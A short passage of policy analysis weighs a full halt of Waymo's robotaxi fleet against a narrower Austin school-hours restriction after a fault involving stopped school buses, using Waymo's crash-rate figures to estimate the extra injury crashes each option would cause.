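Crash rates still matter when regulators decide how to respond to a failure. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, if a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week stopped completely and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 12 more injury crashes every week. That is a lot of harm to accept in order to fix a fault that has not injured anyone.

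A narrower restriction would lead to far fewer extra crashes. Austin's school district asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling. Suppose Waymo drives 400,000 miles a week in Austin and a tenth of them fall in those hours. At Waymo's Austin rates, not driving those 40,000 miles would lead to about one extra injury crash every nine weeks. It would also remove the risk of a Waymo hitting a child getting off a bus, a risk nobody can yet estimate from the record. Waymo's average record is a good reason to keep the fleet running, but it does little to justify driving near stopped school buses before the fault is fixed.
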